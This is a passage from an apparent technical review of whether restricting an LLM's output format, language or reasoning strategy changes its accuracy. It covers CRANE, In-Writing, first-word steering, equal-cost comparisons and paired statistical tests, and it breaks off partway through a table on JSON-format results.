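Suppose a model must decide whether a driver can get from one town to another on a map of one-way roads. The route may need three roads or three thousand, but the model has the same number of layers for both. Most theorists believe this problem is outside TC<sup>0</sup>, though nobody has proved it. A model with no limit on how much it writes could list the towns reachable by one road, then those reachable by two, and so on. More generally, for any computer program there is a model that can carry out the program's steps one by one if it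 can write a token for each.

This result doesn't rule out action menus. Banerjee and colleagues also proved that a restricted output can keep the full power of free reasoning if it has the form

$$\underbrace{\gamma_1\,\gamma_2 \cdots \gamma_t}_{\text{reasoning}}\;\underbrace{a}_{\text{answer}}$$

where each γ comes from a fixed, finite set of symbols and a is one of the permitted answers. Each symbol records one step of the computation. The set is in effect a menu, and it works because the model can use its items as many times as the problem requires. What reduces the model's power is a limit on the length of the reasoning, and a short list of step types doesn't impose one.

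The theorem could still apply to a menu of actions if the menu limited both the number of steps and the wording of each step. If rStar's five actions were fixed phrases and the program allowed only five steps, there would be at most a few thousand possible chains of reasoning. But in rStar, the model carries out each action in its own words, so a five-step chain can contain a long computation.

The theorem also has little bearing on any particular system. Even a limit of 100,000 tokens makes the set of possible outputs finite, so the result concerns what happens as problems grow without end. The positive half shows that a suitable model exists for each program, but not that training will produce one. A set of permitted actions that is sufficient in theory may still lack the ones that a real model has learned to use.

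### Switching the constraint on and off

CRANE applies the theorem's lesson by leaving the reasoning unrestricted and masking only the passages that another program has to read. The model learns from the prompt and its worked examples to put formulas inside double angle brackets. The opening pair switches the mask on and the closing pair switches it off, much as in Logic Guide. This can happen several times in one answer, since the model may also write formulas while reasoning.

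Banerjee and colleagues tested CRANE on GSM-Symbolic, a version of GSM8K in which variables replace the names and numbers and the answer is a formula. In one problem, someone hires a vehicle and gets some hours free, then pays one price for the first paid hour and a multiple of that price for each later hour. With the mask on from the first token, the model wrote a syntactically valid formula that wrongly charged for the free hours. With a free chain of thought, it found the right approach but made a syntax error. With CRANE, it wrote a formula that was both correct and syntactically valid.

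These are the accuracies for five of the nine models:

| | No chain of thought | Mask from the first token | Free chain of thought | CRANE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 27 | 29 | 29 | 38 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 21 | 26 | 30 | 33 |
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 12 | 13 | 21 | 31 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-14B | 42 | 42 | 42 | 45 |
| QwQ-32B | 37 | 38 | 43 | 46 |

Masking from the first token did about as well as asking for the formula without a chain of thought, and was never more than one point worse in any of the nine models. The mask itself therefore did little damage here. The masked models lacked room to reason, which improved scores by up to eight points, though not for Qwen2.5-Coder-14B.

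CRANE and a free chain of thought both let the model reason, so CRANE's lead of two to ten points must come from something else. Part of it comes from fewer syntax errors. For Qwen2.5-Math-7B, 18 percent of the formulas from free reasoning were invalid, compared with 6 percent of CRANE's.

A second test, on FOLIO, makes it clearer that having space to reason matters more than being unconstrained. Models had to translate 203 expert-written reasoning problems into formal logic, and the grammar allowed them to reason in comments. This time, masking from the first token, which applied the grammar to the whole output, beat a free chain of thought for all three models, by 0.5, 7.4 and 9.4 points. CRANE beat masking by a further 3 to 7 points.

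### Waiting until the reasoning ends

A model that opens the brackets too early brings the mask into its own reasoning. In-Writing, a method from January 2026, avoids this by waiting until the model has finished. Nguyen, Silva and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking Before Constraining*, describe the procedure. The model reasons freely until it produces the token that would normally end its output. Instead of stopping there, the decoder switches on the mask and has the model write a short JSON object containing the final answer. The probability of an answer a to a question x is then

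$$P(\text{answer } a) = \sum_{r} \underbrace{P(r \mid x)}_{\text{free reasoning}}\;\underbrace{P_C(a \mid x, r)}_{\text{masked answer}}$$

where the sum runs over all possible chains of reasoning r, and the C marks a probability after masking, as in the first section. The format affects how the model writes the answer but has no effect on the probability of any chain of reasoning.

The choice of trigger strongly affects accuracy. In an earlier version, the mask also switched on at an opening curly bracket, which models sometimes write in the middle of a calculation. Qwen3.5-9B scored 61.9 percent on GSM8K with both triggers and 93.4 percent with the end-of-output token alone.

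The most informative comparison is with a mask that applies from the start and requires a JSON object with one field for reasoning and one for the answer. The accuracies are averages over nine wordings of the prompt, none with worked examples. In the shuffled-objects task, the model tracks people who swap partners or possessions.

| | GSM8K, mask from start | In-Writing | Last letters, mask from start | In-Writing | Shuffled objects, mask from start | In-Writing |
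|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama3-8B | 48.9 | 77.9 | 28.0 | 70.3 | 15.7 | 39.2 |
| Qwen3-8B | 89.2 | 91.8 | 78.4 | 74.0 | 84.6 | 89.2 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 85.7 | 93.4 | 77.0 | 91.7 | 92.7 | 95.1 |

Delaying the mask usually helped, and it helped the oldest model by far the most. But Qwen3-8B did worse on last letters, and Qwen3.5-2B scored 50.5 percent on shuffled objects with In-Writing, compared with 61.7 percent with the mask on from the start. The theorem can't explain the gains or the losses, because the JSON had a field for reasoning of any length.

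In-Writing also scored far higher than ordinary free generation in some tests, but the reasoning was identical, so it can't explain the difference. Llama3-8B scored 1 percent on shuffled objects with free generation and 39.2 percent with In-Writing. In one example, the model concluded that Bob was dancing with Helga, but the task required the letter of an option. In-Writing added the correct letter, A, using a few extra tokens.

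The same example also shows that free reasoning can reach the right answer through wrong steps, which a test of accuracy does not detect. Bob does end up with Helga, but the model gave both Bob and Eve the wrong partner in the second swap, and after the last swap it had Helga dancing with two people.

Cleanly separating reasoning from output does not ensure that the two agree. On a GSM8K pension problem with a correct answer of 25,000, one model's reasoning ended with $52,500, but the JSON field contained 52.

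On GSM-Symbolic, Nguyen, Silva and colleagues report that In-Writing scored 77 percent with Qwen2.5-Coder-14B, 32 points more than CRANE. This gap overstates In-Writing's advantage, because they graded their own outputs by hand and accepted any form of division or rounding, but copied CRANE's scores from the original paper, which used a program to test whether formulas were equivalent. They do identify a small weakness in CRANE, whose designers left out an operation that some problems needed. Its grammar for formulas included a function that cuts off decimals but none that rounds to the nearest whole number, so models cut off decimals in problems that called for rounding.

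### Reasoning in the user's language

Both hybrid methods assume that nobody needs to restrict the reasoning itself, but users sometimes do, for example because they want to read it. *When Models Reason in Your Language* (Qi, Chen and colleagues, May 2025) measured how much performance a model loses when it is made to think in the user's language.

The researchers used 370 questions in eleven languages, drawn from AIME, GPQA and MGSM, a multilingual set of grade-school problems. They first told each model which language to think in, but the models often used a different one. R1-Distill-32B nearly always used English when told to think in French about AIME problems, and often used Chinese when told to think in Japanese. The researchers then began the model's reasoning with a sentence in the desired language, such as "By request, I will start thinking in French", and let the model continue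 freely.

For R1-Distill-32B on AIME, this raised the share of reasoning in the right language from 46 to 98 percent and lowered accuracy from 26 to 17 percent. The table gives accuracy before and after the sentence was added:

| | AIME | GPQA | MGSM |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill, 1.5B | 4.8 → 2.7 | 10.5 → 6.9 | 28.6 → 21.8 |
| R1-Distill, 7B | 17.4 → 8.3 | 25.5 → 19.2 | 50.5 → 48.9 |
| R1-Distill, 14B | 27.2 → 14.4 | 40.5 → 29.1 | 68.1 → 63.9 |
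| R1-Distill, 32B | 25.5 → 17.0 | 40.3 → 33.4 | 70.2 → 71.7 |
| Skywork-OR1, 7B | 31.2 → 17.2 | 26.6 → 23.4 | 57.3 → 51.7 |
| Skywork-OR1, 32B | 44.8 → 29.6 | 53.6 → 39.8 | 75.4 → 71.9 |

Qi and colleagues conclude that the loss shrinks as models get larger. That is broadly true on MGSM, the easiest set, where the largest R1-Distill model gained slightly. On AIME, the R1-Distill models lost 2.1, 9.1, 12.8 and 8.5 points, from smallest to largest. The smallest model lost the fewest points, but its accuracy was already low. As a share of the original score, the AIME loss was about a third for both 32B models and between 44 and 52 percent for the smaller ones. On GPQA, the larger Skywork model lost more than the smaller one, both in points and as a share of its original score.

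Supporters of free reasoning can point to this experiment because accuracy fell under a restriction that looks harmless. A model can make any argument in French that it can make in English. A likely explanation is that models reason best in the kind of text they were trained on, and the R1-Distill models were trained mostly on English and Chinese. If so, prescribing a strategy could also lower accuracy when its steps are unlike anything in the training data. This is an inference, since prescribing a language is very different from prescribing a strategy.

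The evidence is mixed on whether more practice in a language reduces the loss of accuracy from reasoning in it. Qi and colleagues trained the 7B model on 100 examples each in Japanese, Thai and Telugu. It then used the right language almost always in Thai and Telugu and about 80 percent of the time in Japanese, but it was still less accurate than before, and 250 examples did not reliably help. *Language as a Latent Variable for Reasoning Optimization* (2026) reports that, after reinforcement learning in several languages, a single opening word such as "D'accord" kept the reasoning in the user's language in every language tested except Swahili, with only a small loss of accuracy. Rewarding the model during training for using the right language reduced accuracy more, especially in languages with little training data.

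*A Comprehensive Evaluation of Multilingual Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2025) also found that models follow a language instruction poorly, and that forcing the opening of their reasoning into the requested language makes them comply but often lowers accuracy. Reasoning in the language of the question lowers accuracy on tasks that need a lot of reasoning but raises it on questions about a particular culture, according to a summary of earlier experiments in *Building Multilingual Bridges* (2026).

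Free reasoning can also lead a model to break a rule about its output when the rule is requested but not enforced. *Hidden Language Consistency Phenomena in Reasoning LLMs* (2026) describes a test in which models could reason in any language but were asked to answer in a specific one. On the hardest problems, Phi-4-mini-reasoning answered in the requested language less than 90 percent of the time for seven of eight languages.

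### When the default way of reasoning is wrong

The main objection to free reasoning is that a model's habits may not suit the problem. Nguyen, Shojaee and colleagues tested this in May 2026 by fixing only the first word of the reasoning. They used R1-Distill models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters, which learned from a mixture of DeepSeek-V3's direct solutions and DeepSeek-R1's more hesitant ones. "Okay" or "Alright" reliably led to backtracking, in which the model checks its steps and tries alternatives, while "To" tended to lead to a direct solution.

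On four sets of mathematics problems, the choice of opening changed accuracy by up to 20 percent and response length by a factor of up to 5.8. Responses that opened with "Okay" or "Alright" were longer and more accurate. This effect is clearer than the effect of forcing the opening "Let's think step by step", which had mixed results in the tests described in the first section.

The largest effect was on counterfactual arithmetic, which uses familiar operations under unfamiliar rules. One question asks for 66 + 50 in base 7, where columns carry at seven instead of ten. Left to itself, the 8B model worked straight through, mishandled the carry and answered 116. When its reasoning opened with "Okay", it converted both numbers to base 10 (48 + 35 = 83), converted the sum back, and then added the original numbers directly as a check. Both methods gave the correct answer, 146. Across such questions,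 forcing backtracking improved performance by up to 60 percent, though the researchers don't say whether this means percentage points or a relative gain.

On simple factual questions, the models' default was closer to the long style, and the opposite intervention, a direct opening, made them more accurate. When its reasoning opened with "The", the 1.5B model correctly named Athens as the capital of Greece. When it opened with "Okay", the model recalled Athens, began to doubt the answer, and settled on Thessaloniki after several paragraphs. By default, then, the models checked too little when the rules were unfamiliar and too much when they only had to recall a fact.

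Nguyen, Shojaee and colleagues trace such habits to training examples that show which route worked but not the reason for choosing it. They tested this with problems in which a chain of definitions splits into two branches and only one leads to the variable in question. As training on correct solutions continued, a single attempt became more likely to succeed, but the share of problems solved at least once in many attempts rose and then fell. The models had come to assign high probability to one branch, whether or not it was right, and reordering the definitions could change which branch they favored. When the training solutions included a reason for each choice, the decline disappeared.

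The same decline appeared under reinforcement learning that rewarded correct answers. This is direct evidence against the hope that a model trained on outcomes will learn the right moves. Zhou and colleagues rewarded variety in their trained planner to counter the same narrowing.

Supporters of free reasoning have two good replies. First, the R1-Distill models learned by imitating another model's outputs, so they show little about what training on outcomes can do, and the reinforcement-learning test used very small models on an artificial task. Second, the intervention gives little support to menus of permitted actions or prescribed strategies, since the models already knew how to backtrack and needed only one word to start. But someone still has to choose that word, and a rule that every answer must begin with "Okay" would have corrected the base-7 sum but made the model name Thessaloniki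 as the capital of Greece.

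## How to test whether a constraint improves reliability

Many of the gains described so far are hard to interpret because the restricted and free versions differed in more than the restriction. A good test keeps everything else equal and checks both that the model reasoned differently and whether chance could explain the result. The examples here concern accuracy, but the same steps apply to consistency or the parse rate.

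### What has to be equal

A prompt that restricts reasoning often also contains a fuller description of the task or a reminder to be careful. If the unrestricted prompt lacks these additions, their effect will look like an effect of the restriction. In *From Apparent Search Gains to Selection Failures*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had models plan disaster responses by combining 26 software tools into workflows. They counted a task as a success if at least one of many attempts was correct. With GPT-4o-mini, a program labelled as tree search succeeded on 153 of 183 tasks and plain sampling on 139. However, the program had its own prompt, and in this set-up it never used earlier attempts to guide later ones. With the same prompt, plain sampling succeeded on 154.

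Output format and answer extraction can create a false gain in a similar way. Suppose free reasoning solves 70 percent of problems, but the grading program can't find the answer in 6 percent of responses, with the same failure rate for right and wrong answers. Measured accuracy is then 65.8 percent. A strategy prompt that also asks for the answer on its own line could appear to gain 4.2 points without improving the reasoning. Both prompts therefore need the same instruction about the final answer, and the experimenter should report how many responses the program couldn't read.

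Using the same extraction program for both versions doesn't always make the comparison fair. Chen and colleagues applied one set of repair rules to the layout of every workflow. The repairs added eight tasks to the supposed tree search's score and none to the score of plain sampling with its original prompt, so they produced more than half of the tree search's 14-task lead.

Differences in sampling settings can also be mistaken for an effect of the constraint. Mirzaei (2026), in *Sample More, Reflect Less*, tested Plan-and-Solve, which tells a model to write a plan before solving the problem. On 150 competition problems, Qwen2.5-3B scored 60.7 percent with it, 4.9 points above ordinary chains of thought of similar length. But Plan-and-Solve ran at a temperature of zero, and the ordinary chains ran at 0.7. At zero, an ordinary chain scored 61.3 percent, so planning itself had added nothing.

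Elaborate methods most often gain an unfair advantage by using more samples or tokens than the baseline. With the same model and problems, taking a majority vote over 16 reasoning chains raised accuracy from 55.7 to 69.3 percent. A method that generates as much text as those 16 chains therefore has to beat 69.3 percent before any improvement can be attributed to its way of reasoning. Tokens are usually a better measure to match than samples, because one prompt may produce much longer responses than another.

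### Structured methods against plain sampling at equal cost

To compare methods at equal token use, Mirzaei generated 16 free chains per question and calculated the accuracy of a vote over each number of chains from 1 to 16. This gives a curve of accuracy against tokens, so each method can be compared with voting at the same number of tokens. For example, Self-Refine, in which a model repeatedly criticizes and rewrites its answer, used 1,784 tokens per grade-school problem with a 1.5-billion-parameter model, about as many as six free chains. Self-Refine scored 72.0 percent, while voting with that many tokens scored 78.3 percent.

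The study covered seven methods, three small models and two sets of mathematics problems, though not in every combination. None of the 36 comparisons showed a method reliably beating the vote. Ten showed it doing reliably worse, and in all ten the model had inspected its own output. These are the results for the largest model, Qwen2.5-7B, on competition problems:

| | Tokens per question | Accuracy | Vote at the same cost | Difference in points (95% interval) |
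|---|---|---|---|---|
| One chain of thought | 543 | 66.7 | 67.9 | −1.2 (−5.3 to 2.7) |
| Self-Refine | 2,627 | 66.7 | 73.0 | −6.3 (−11.1 to −2.0) |
| Reflect and retry, three rounds | 3,206 | 63.3 | 73.5 | −10.1 (−15.0 to −5.7) |
| Eight chains, model picks the best | 4,335 | 71.3 | 73.7 | −2.4 (−6.2 to 1.2) |

The model's choice in the last row can also be compared with a vote over the same eight chains, so that only the way of choosing differs. On these problems, the vote was more accurate by 17.3 points for the 3B model but by only 1.3 points for the 7B model. A method can therefore do badly because the model judges poorly, and that result may not hold for a stronger model.

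Chen and colleagues tested something closer to an action menu. Their search combined rephrasing, direct answering, a chain of thought, division into parts and self-refinement, much like the menus of rStar and HiAR-ICL. The table shows the number of tasks, out of 183, on which each method found a correct workflow and on which it finally returned one:

| | Found, plain sampling | Found, five actions | Returned, plain sampling | Returned, five actions |
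|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 139 | 146 | 121 | 123 |
| Qwen3.5-9B, run 1 | 159 | 147 | 129 | 122 |
| Qwen3.5-9B, run 2 | 162 | 147 | 128 | 122 |

Token use was nearly equal for GPT-4o-mini, and the menu used about 8 percent more tokens for Qwen3.5-9B. The small lead with GPT-4o-mini could be due to chance, while the menu found significantly fewer correct workflows with Qwen3.5-9B. A pilot in which scores guided the search also found no significant advantage, but it had only 40 tasks and could easily have missed a real advantage.

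Search does better than repeated sampling in some comparisons. In *Aligning Tree-Search Policies with Fixed Token Budgets in Test-Time Scaling of LLMs*, Miyamoto, Oba and Okazaki (2026) gave several methods the same budgets of 10,000, 20,000 and 30,000 output tokens. On the hardest problems in MATH500, ordinary tree search scored an average of 0.7 to 3.7 points lower than repeated sampling for all three models. A version that explores less as the budget runs out scored an average of 0.7 to 3.3 points higher than repeated sampling. This search chooses among steps that the model writes freely, so the result supports search but provides no evidence for limiting the model to a menu of permitted actions.

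The budgets also leave out the tokens used by a 7B reward model, which scores every step in the search but only complete answers in repeated sampling. Wei, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When LLM Meets Tree Search*, propose that researchers estimate the full cost as

$$C \approx 2P_{\text{model}}T_{\text{model}} + 2P_{\text{scorer}}T_{\text{scorer}} + C_{\text{verify}}$$

where each P is a number of parameters, each T is a number of tokens processed, and the last term covers other checks, such as running code. If a 7B scorer processes as many tokens as a 7B model, it doubles the cost. With Qwen2.5-7B, the budget-aware search led repeated sampling by only 2.5 points, so counting the scorer might change which method wins.

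The methods being compared also need access to the same useful information, not just equal compute. In *Don't Get Lost in the Trees* (2025), tree search scored 81.8 percent on GSM8K with about 550 tokens per problem, while voting scored 75.3 percent with 830, but only the search had a trained verifier to guide it. Miyamoto and colleagues had no reward model for partial solutions to a set of physics problems, so they completed each partial solution five times and scored it by how often the result matched the official answer. This search can only be run on problems whose answers are already known. With these scores, ordinary search using Qwen2.5-7B averaged 23.7 percent, compared with 14.7 percent for repeated sampling.

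Results at a single token budget can also mislead, because a method may look good at one budget and bad at another. *Revisiting Tree Search for LLMs* (2026) reports that a standard search modelled on the game-playing program AlphaZero stopped improving on GSM8K as its token budget grew, and then got worse.

### A useless strategy or an ignored instruction

If a strategy prompt doesn't change accuracy, the strategy may not help, or the model may not have used it. Telling these apart requires measuring how often the model uses the strategy both with and without the instruction, since models use many strategies unprompted.

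Suppose an instruction to look for contradictions raises use of that strategy from 20 to 60 percent of responses, and raises accuracy by 2 points. The instruction changed the strategy in only 40 percent of responses. If the whole gain came from those, their accuracy rose by

$$\frac{\text{change in accuracy}}{\text{change in use}} = \frac{2\ \text{points}}{0.60 - 0.20} = 5\ \text{points}$$

In 100 responses, 20 would have used the strategy anyway, 40 still don't use it, and 40 switch to it. Two extra correct answers among those 40 make 5 percent. Medical researchers make the same correction in trials where some patients don't take the drug. It depends on four assumptions:

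- The two groups of responses are comparable, for example because the model attempts the same problems with the same settings.
- The instruction affects accuracy only by making the model use the strategy. If it also makes answers easier to extract, and this accounts for the 2 points, the strategy's true effect is zero.
- The instruction never causes the model to abandon the strategy where it would otherwise have used it.
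- The labels are accurate. If half of the apparent increase consists of responses that mention contradictions without looking for any, the real change in use is 20 points and the estimated effect is 10.

The second assumption is the hardest to satisfy, because a strategy prompt usually also changes the length and layout of a response. The correction also magnifies the uncertainty. If the 95 percent interval for the 2-point gain runs from −1 to 5, the interval for the corrected gain runs from −2.5 to 12.5, even if the rates of use are known exactly. For Phi-4 and chain construction in the four-strategy study, the correction raises the estimated gain from 1.8 points to 3.7, but it doesn't make it any more certain that there was a gain.

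Comparing the responses that followed the instruction with those that didn't can be misleading, because a strategy may be easier to carry out on easy problems. The responses that followed it would then be more accurate even if the strategy did nothing.

Another option is to enforce the procedure. Mirzaei did this with Reflexion, a method in which the model judges its own answer, and reflects and tries again if it thinks the answer is wrong. The 1.5B model judged all its answers correct, so it never retried and in effect produced an ordinary chain of thought. Its score on grade-school problems, 74.0 percent, was close to the 72.0 percent for ordinary chain of thought and doesn't measure the value of reflection. When Mirzaei forced three rounds of reflection, the model scored 71.3 percent, compared with 76.3 percent for a vote using the same amount of compute. On competition problems, forced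 reflection scored 9 points lower than the vote, a statistically significant difference.

### A paired test on 500 problems

Suppose a model attempts the same 500 problems with free reasoning and under a constraint:

| | Solved under the constraint | Not solved under the constraint |
|---|---|---|
| Solved with free reasoning | 310 | 40 |
| Not solved with free reasoning | 22 | 128 |

Free reasoning solves 350 problems (70.0 percent) and constrained reasoning solves 332 (66.4 percent), a gap of 3.6 points. The 438 problems with the same result both times don't help to decide which version is better. If the constraint made no difference, each of the other 62 would be equally likely to favour either version, like the toss of a coin. McNemar's test measures how far the split departs from even:

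$$\chi^2 = \frac{(40-22)^2}{40+22} = \frac{324}{62} \approx 5.23$$

This corresponds to a p-value of about 0.02, which is the chance of a split at least this uneven if the constraint had no effect. A common adjustment for small counts, the continuity correction, subtracts 1 from the difference before squaring it and raises the p-value to about 0.03. The 95 percent interval for the loss is roughly 0.5 to 6.7 points.

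Without the pairing, the same data would be much weaker evidence of a difference. Treating 70.0 and 66.4 percent as scores on two separate sets of 500 problems gives a p-value of about 0.22. Much of the variation in such a comparison comes from some problems being harder than others, and pairing removes that variation.

The p-value of 0.02 is also valid only if the experimenter planned just this one comparison. When three constraints are tested, at least one is more likely to look harmful or helpful by luck. A simple correction is to divide the usual threshold of 0.05 by three, and this result would not be significant at the new threshold of 0.017. In Mirzaei's study, 15 of the 36 differences looked significant before correction. Ten remained significant after correcting within each combination of model and problem set, and two after correcting across all 36.

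### Why a null result does not show equality

Suppose the 62 problems had split 36 to 26 in favor of free reasoning, a lead of 2 points with a p-value of about 0.20. The 95 percent interval for the constraint's effect would run from a loss of 5.1 points to a gain of 1.1, so the test would be too small to rule out a serious loss. If an experimenter reported only that the constraint made no significant difference, readers might conclude that it's harmless.

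Mirzaei found no reliable difference from voting in 26 comparisons. With 150 questions each, the study could typically detect only differences of at least five or six points, so those methods may still be somewhat better or worse than voting.

To show that two versions are equally accurate for practical purposes, the experimenter has to choose in advance the largest difference that wouldn't matter, called the equivalence margin. The usual procedure, two one-sided tests (TOST), checks whether the data rule out both a loss and a gain larger than the margin. At the 5 percent level, both tests succeed only if the 90 percent confidence interval for the difference lies entirely within the margin.

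With 62 mixed results in 500 problems, that interval extends about 2.6 points either side of the measured difference, so even two identical scores would fail to show equivalence within 2 points. At the same rate of mixed results, showing equivalence would take about 840 problems if the scores were identical, and more if they differed.

### Three prompts on a law school test

Ku (2026), in *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score*, used equivalence testing to find out whether prompts affect reasoning models. The LSAT is the American law school admission test, with multiple-choice questions on logical reasoning and reading comprehension. Eight models answered each question under three prompts:

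- The minimal prompt presented the question and asked for the answer.
- The structured prompt cast the model as an instructor with a perfect score and prescribed five steps. For logical reasoning, these were to identify the premises and conclusion, name the pattern of reasoning, find the gap or flaw, eliminate each wrong option with a reason, and verify the choice.
- The constrained prompt told the model to reply with only the letter of the answer.

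The constrained prompt tests an output format, because it restricted only the visible reply and the models could still reason at length beforehand. Only the structured prompt tests a prescribed strategy.

Ku compared the three prompts with Cochran's Q test, which extends McNemar's test to more than two conditions. For three prompts, the formula simplifies to

$$Q = \frac{3\left[(G_1-\bar G)^2 + (G_2-\bar G)^2 + (G_3-\bar G)^2\right]}{m}$$

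where each G is the number of correct answers under one prompt, G with a bar is their average, and m is the number of questions that the model got right under some prompts and wrong under others. On a 77-question test released after the models' training data ended, R1-Distill-Llama-8B answered 41, 46 and 54 questions correctly. The average is 47, and the published Q implies that m was 28, so Q is 3 × (36 + 1 + 49) / 28, or 9.21. The p-value is 0.01, apparently in favour of replying with only a letter.

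That advantage disappeared on a larger set of 1,037 questions from ten older tests:

| | Minimal | Structured | Letter only | p-value (Cochran's Q) | Pairs of prompts equivalent within 2 points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 98.8 | 98.6 | 98.6 | 0.63 | 3 of 3 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 97.9 | 98.0 | 97.8 | 0.90 | 3 of 3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 98.6 | 97.8 | 98.2 | 0.17 | 3 of 3 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 97.7 | 97.7 | 97.9 | 0.83 | 3 of 3 |
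| Kimi K2 Thinking | 97.2 | 96.5 | 97.0 | 0.53 | 3 of 3 |
| QwQ-32B | 93.2 | 93.3 | 93.2 | 0.97 | 2 of 3 |
| R1-Distill, 7B | 56.7 | 57.9 | 56.6 | 0.67 | 0 of 3 |
| R1-Distill-Llama, 8B | 63.2 | 61.7 | 62.7 | 0.62 | 0 of 3 |

No model shows a significant difference. As the last column shows, the data rule out an overall effect of more than 2 points for the top five models, but not for the two small ones. Small models' answers vary too much for this test. In another experiment, Ku only shuffled the answer options, and the 7B model got 150 questions right only in the original order and 158 only in the new one. With that many answers changing between right and wrong, the 90 percent interval extends about 2.8 points either side of the estimate, so the test could not have shown equivalence within 2 points.

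A 2-point margin is also wide for models that make very few errors. GPT-5 missed about 12 of the 1,037 questions with the minimal prompt, and a 2-point loss would raise that to about 33. On the logical reasoning questions alone, Gemini 2.5 Pro's errors rose from 6 with the minimal prompt to 16 with the structured one (p = 0.009 across the three prompts). Kimi K2 Thinking also did worst on those questions with the structured prompt (p = 0.046). Ku ran 16 such tests, one for each combination of model and question type, so one or two low p-values could be due to chance. But the results don't rule out slight harm from prescribed steps.

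The experiment could detect a moderate effect. Turning off the reasoning phase lowered GPT-5's accuracy on the larger set from 98.8 to 95.5 percent. GPT-5 solved 38 questions only with reasoning and 3 only without it. Claude Opus 4's accuracy fell by 2.5 points with the same change. The structured prompt had no effect of that size on either model, which is good evidence that it made little practical difference to their LSAT scores.

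Ku did not measure whether the prompt changed how the models reasoned. The models may have followed the five steps without benefit, already worked that way, or ignored the instruction and explained the answer in five steps afterwards. Without knowing how often they used the five steps under each prompt, we can't apply the adherence correction, so the equivalence result covers the effect of giving the instruction but not of following it.

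## Does the loss come from the restriction or from the request for it?

A developer who needs JSON usually asks for it in the prompt and masks every token that would break the format. If accuracy then falls, the instruction may have changed how the model reasons, or the mask may have blocked tokens the model needed. Early experiments measured the two effects together, which led to a dispute about the cause. Two papers from 2026 partly settle it. In this section, "reliability" means accuracy, although several results depend on whether an unreadable answer counts as wrong.

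### Worse reasoning, better classification

The dispute began with Tam, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Let Me Speak Freely*, who tested five models that are now several generations old. Each model answered in free text, then with an instruction to reply in JSON with one field for reasoning and one for the answer. Three models also answered in "JSON mode", a setting meant to ensure valid JSON. These are some of the scores, with the diagnosis task requiring a choice among 49 diseases:

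| | Free text | Asked for JSON | JSON mode |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo, last letters | 56.7 | 25.2 | 1.8 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash, last letters | 65.4 | 77.0 | 0.7 |
| Llama 3 8B, last letters | 70.1 | 28.0 | 7.6 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo, GSM8K | 76.6 | 49.3 | 29.9 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash, GSM8K | 89.3 | 89.2 | 47.8 |
| Llama 3 8B, GSM8K | 74.7 | 48.9 | 65.4 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo, diagnosis | 44.1 | 55.5 | 51.9 |
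| Gemini 1.5 Flash, diagnosis | 41.6 | 60.3 | 84.9 |

Tam and colleagues concluded that format restrictions harm reasoning and help classification, where a narrower range of possible answers leaves less room for error.

The scores near zero have a simpler cause, the order of the fields. On last letters, every JSON-mode reply from GPT-3.5 Turbo put the answer before the reasoning, so the test compared answers given after reasoning with answers given without it. When Tam and colleagues later tested GPT-4o-mini with a stricter service that enforces a full schema, most of the loss disappeared. The model scored 91.7 percent on GSM8K with the schema, compared with 94.6 in free text, and did slightly better with the schema on last letters.

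Parsing failures explain another part of the loss. Claude 3 Haiku fell from 86.5 to 23.4 percent on GSM8K when asked for JSON, but the grading program couldn't parse 60 percent of those replies. For Llama 3 8B on the last-letter task, the program failed on fewer than 1 percent of replies, so the 42-point loss must have another cause.

A side experiment in the same paper had already suggested that the loss comes from the request. When the prompt asked for JSON without specifying the fields, GPT-3.5 Turbo's GSM8K score rose from 49.3 to 74.7 percent. Neither version enforced the format, so the 25-point difference came from the wording of the prompt alone.

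### The reply from a company that sells constrained decoding

The company .txt, which sells constrained decoding software and so had a commercial interest in the question, published a reply by Kurt, *Say What You Mean*, in November 2024. Kurt objected that the free and restricted versions had used different prompts. One JSON-mode prompt for Llama 3 8B said "You must use the tool" but didn't name a tool, mention JSON or list the fields.

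Kurt also showed how much the free-text scores depended on a second model, Claude 3 Haiku, which Tam and colleagues used to extract the answer from each response. On one set of recorded last-letter responses, a strict text pattern found the right answer in 35 percent of cases and Claude found it in 57 percent. The strict pattern missed answers such as "e-S-S-E". When Kurt added a few looser patterns, the score rose to 61 percent without a second model.

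Kurt then reran the last-letter task on Llama 3 8B with the same prompt for both versions:

| | Without a mask | With a mask |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt asks for plain text | 66 | 68 |
| Prompt asks for JSON | 73 | 77 |

The mask raised the score slightly with either prompt, but comparing the unmasked JSON score with the masked plain-text score would suggest that masking lowers the score by five points. This supports Kurt's criticism of the original experiment better than it supports the claim that masking improves performance. The test has 150 questions, so a four-point gain is only six questions. The JSON mask also required an answer of exactly four capital letters, which gave the decoder information about the task as well as the layout.

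Castillo (2024), in *Structured outputs can hurt the performance of LLMs*, confirmed the result for Llama 3 8B but found a large loss for GPT-4o-mini on the shuffled-objects task. GPT-4o-mini scored 95.1 percent in free text and 89.8 percent with an enforced JSON schema. With three worked examples in the prompt, the scores were 92.7 and 65.9 percent. But one prompt asked for plain text and the other for JSON, so the loss could have come from the request for JSON, the enforced schema or both.

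### Asking without enforcing

Lee and colleagues separated the effect of the restriction from that of the request in April 2026 by giving models the same format-requesting prompt with and without a mask. They tested six open-weight models and four available only through their developers' services. The formats were JSON, XML, Markdown and LaTeX, and the reasoning tasks were MATH-500, GPQA and a multiple-choice version of ZebraLogic. They gave credit for correct answers even if the format was wrong.

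The open-weight results include 144 comparisons with free text, one for each combination of model, task and format, with and without a mask. Accuracy was significantly lower than with free text in 72 and significantly higher in 4. At the usual threshold of 0.05, chance alone would produce about seven significant results, split between gains and losses, so it could explain the four gains but not the 72 losses. Most of the losses were in mathematics, where accuracy was significantly lower in 40 of 48 comparisons. GPQA showed few significant losses, but it has only 198 questions, so the test could easily have missed a moderate drop.

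When the prompt included both the grammar and examples, the request alone lowered accuracy by an average of 3.9 points, and adding the mask lowered it by another 1.6. Lee and colleagues found a significant effect in 39 combinations, and in 36 of those it was already present before they turned on the mask. They conclude that the loss comes mainly from the prompt.

This holds on average, but not for every model. These are the changes in accuracy on MATH-500 with JSON, in points:

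| | Asked for JSON | Asked and enforced |
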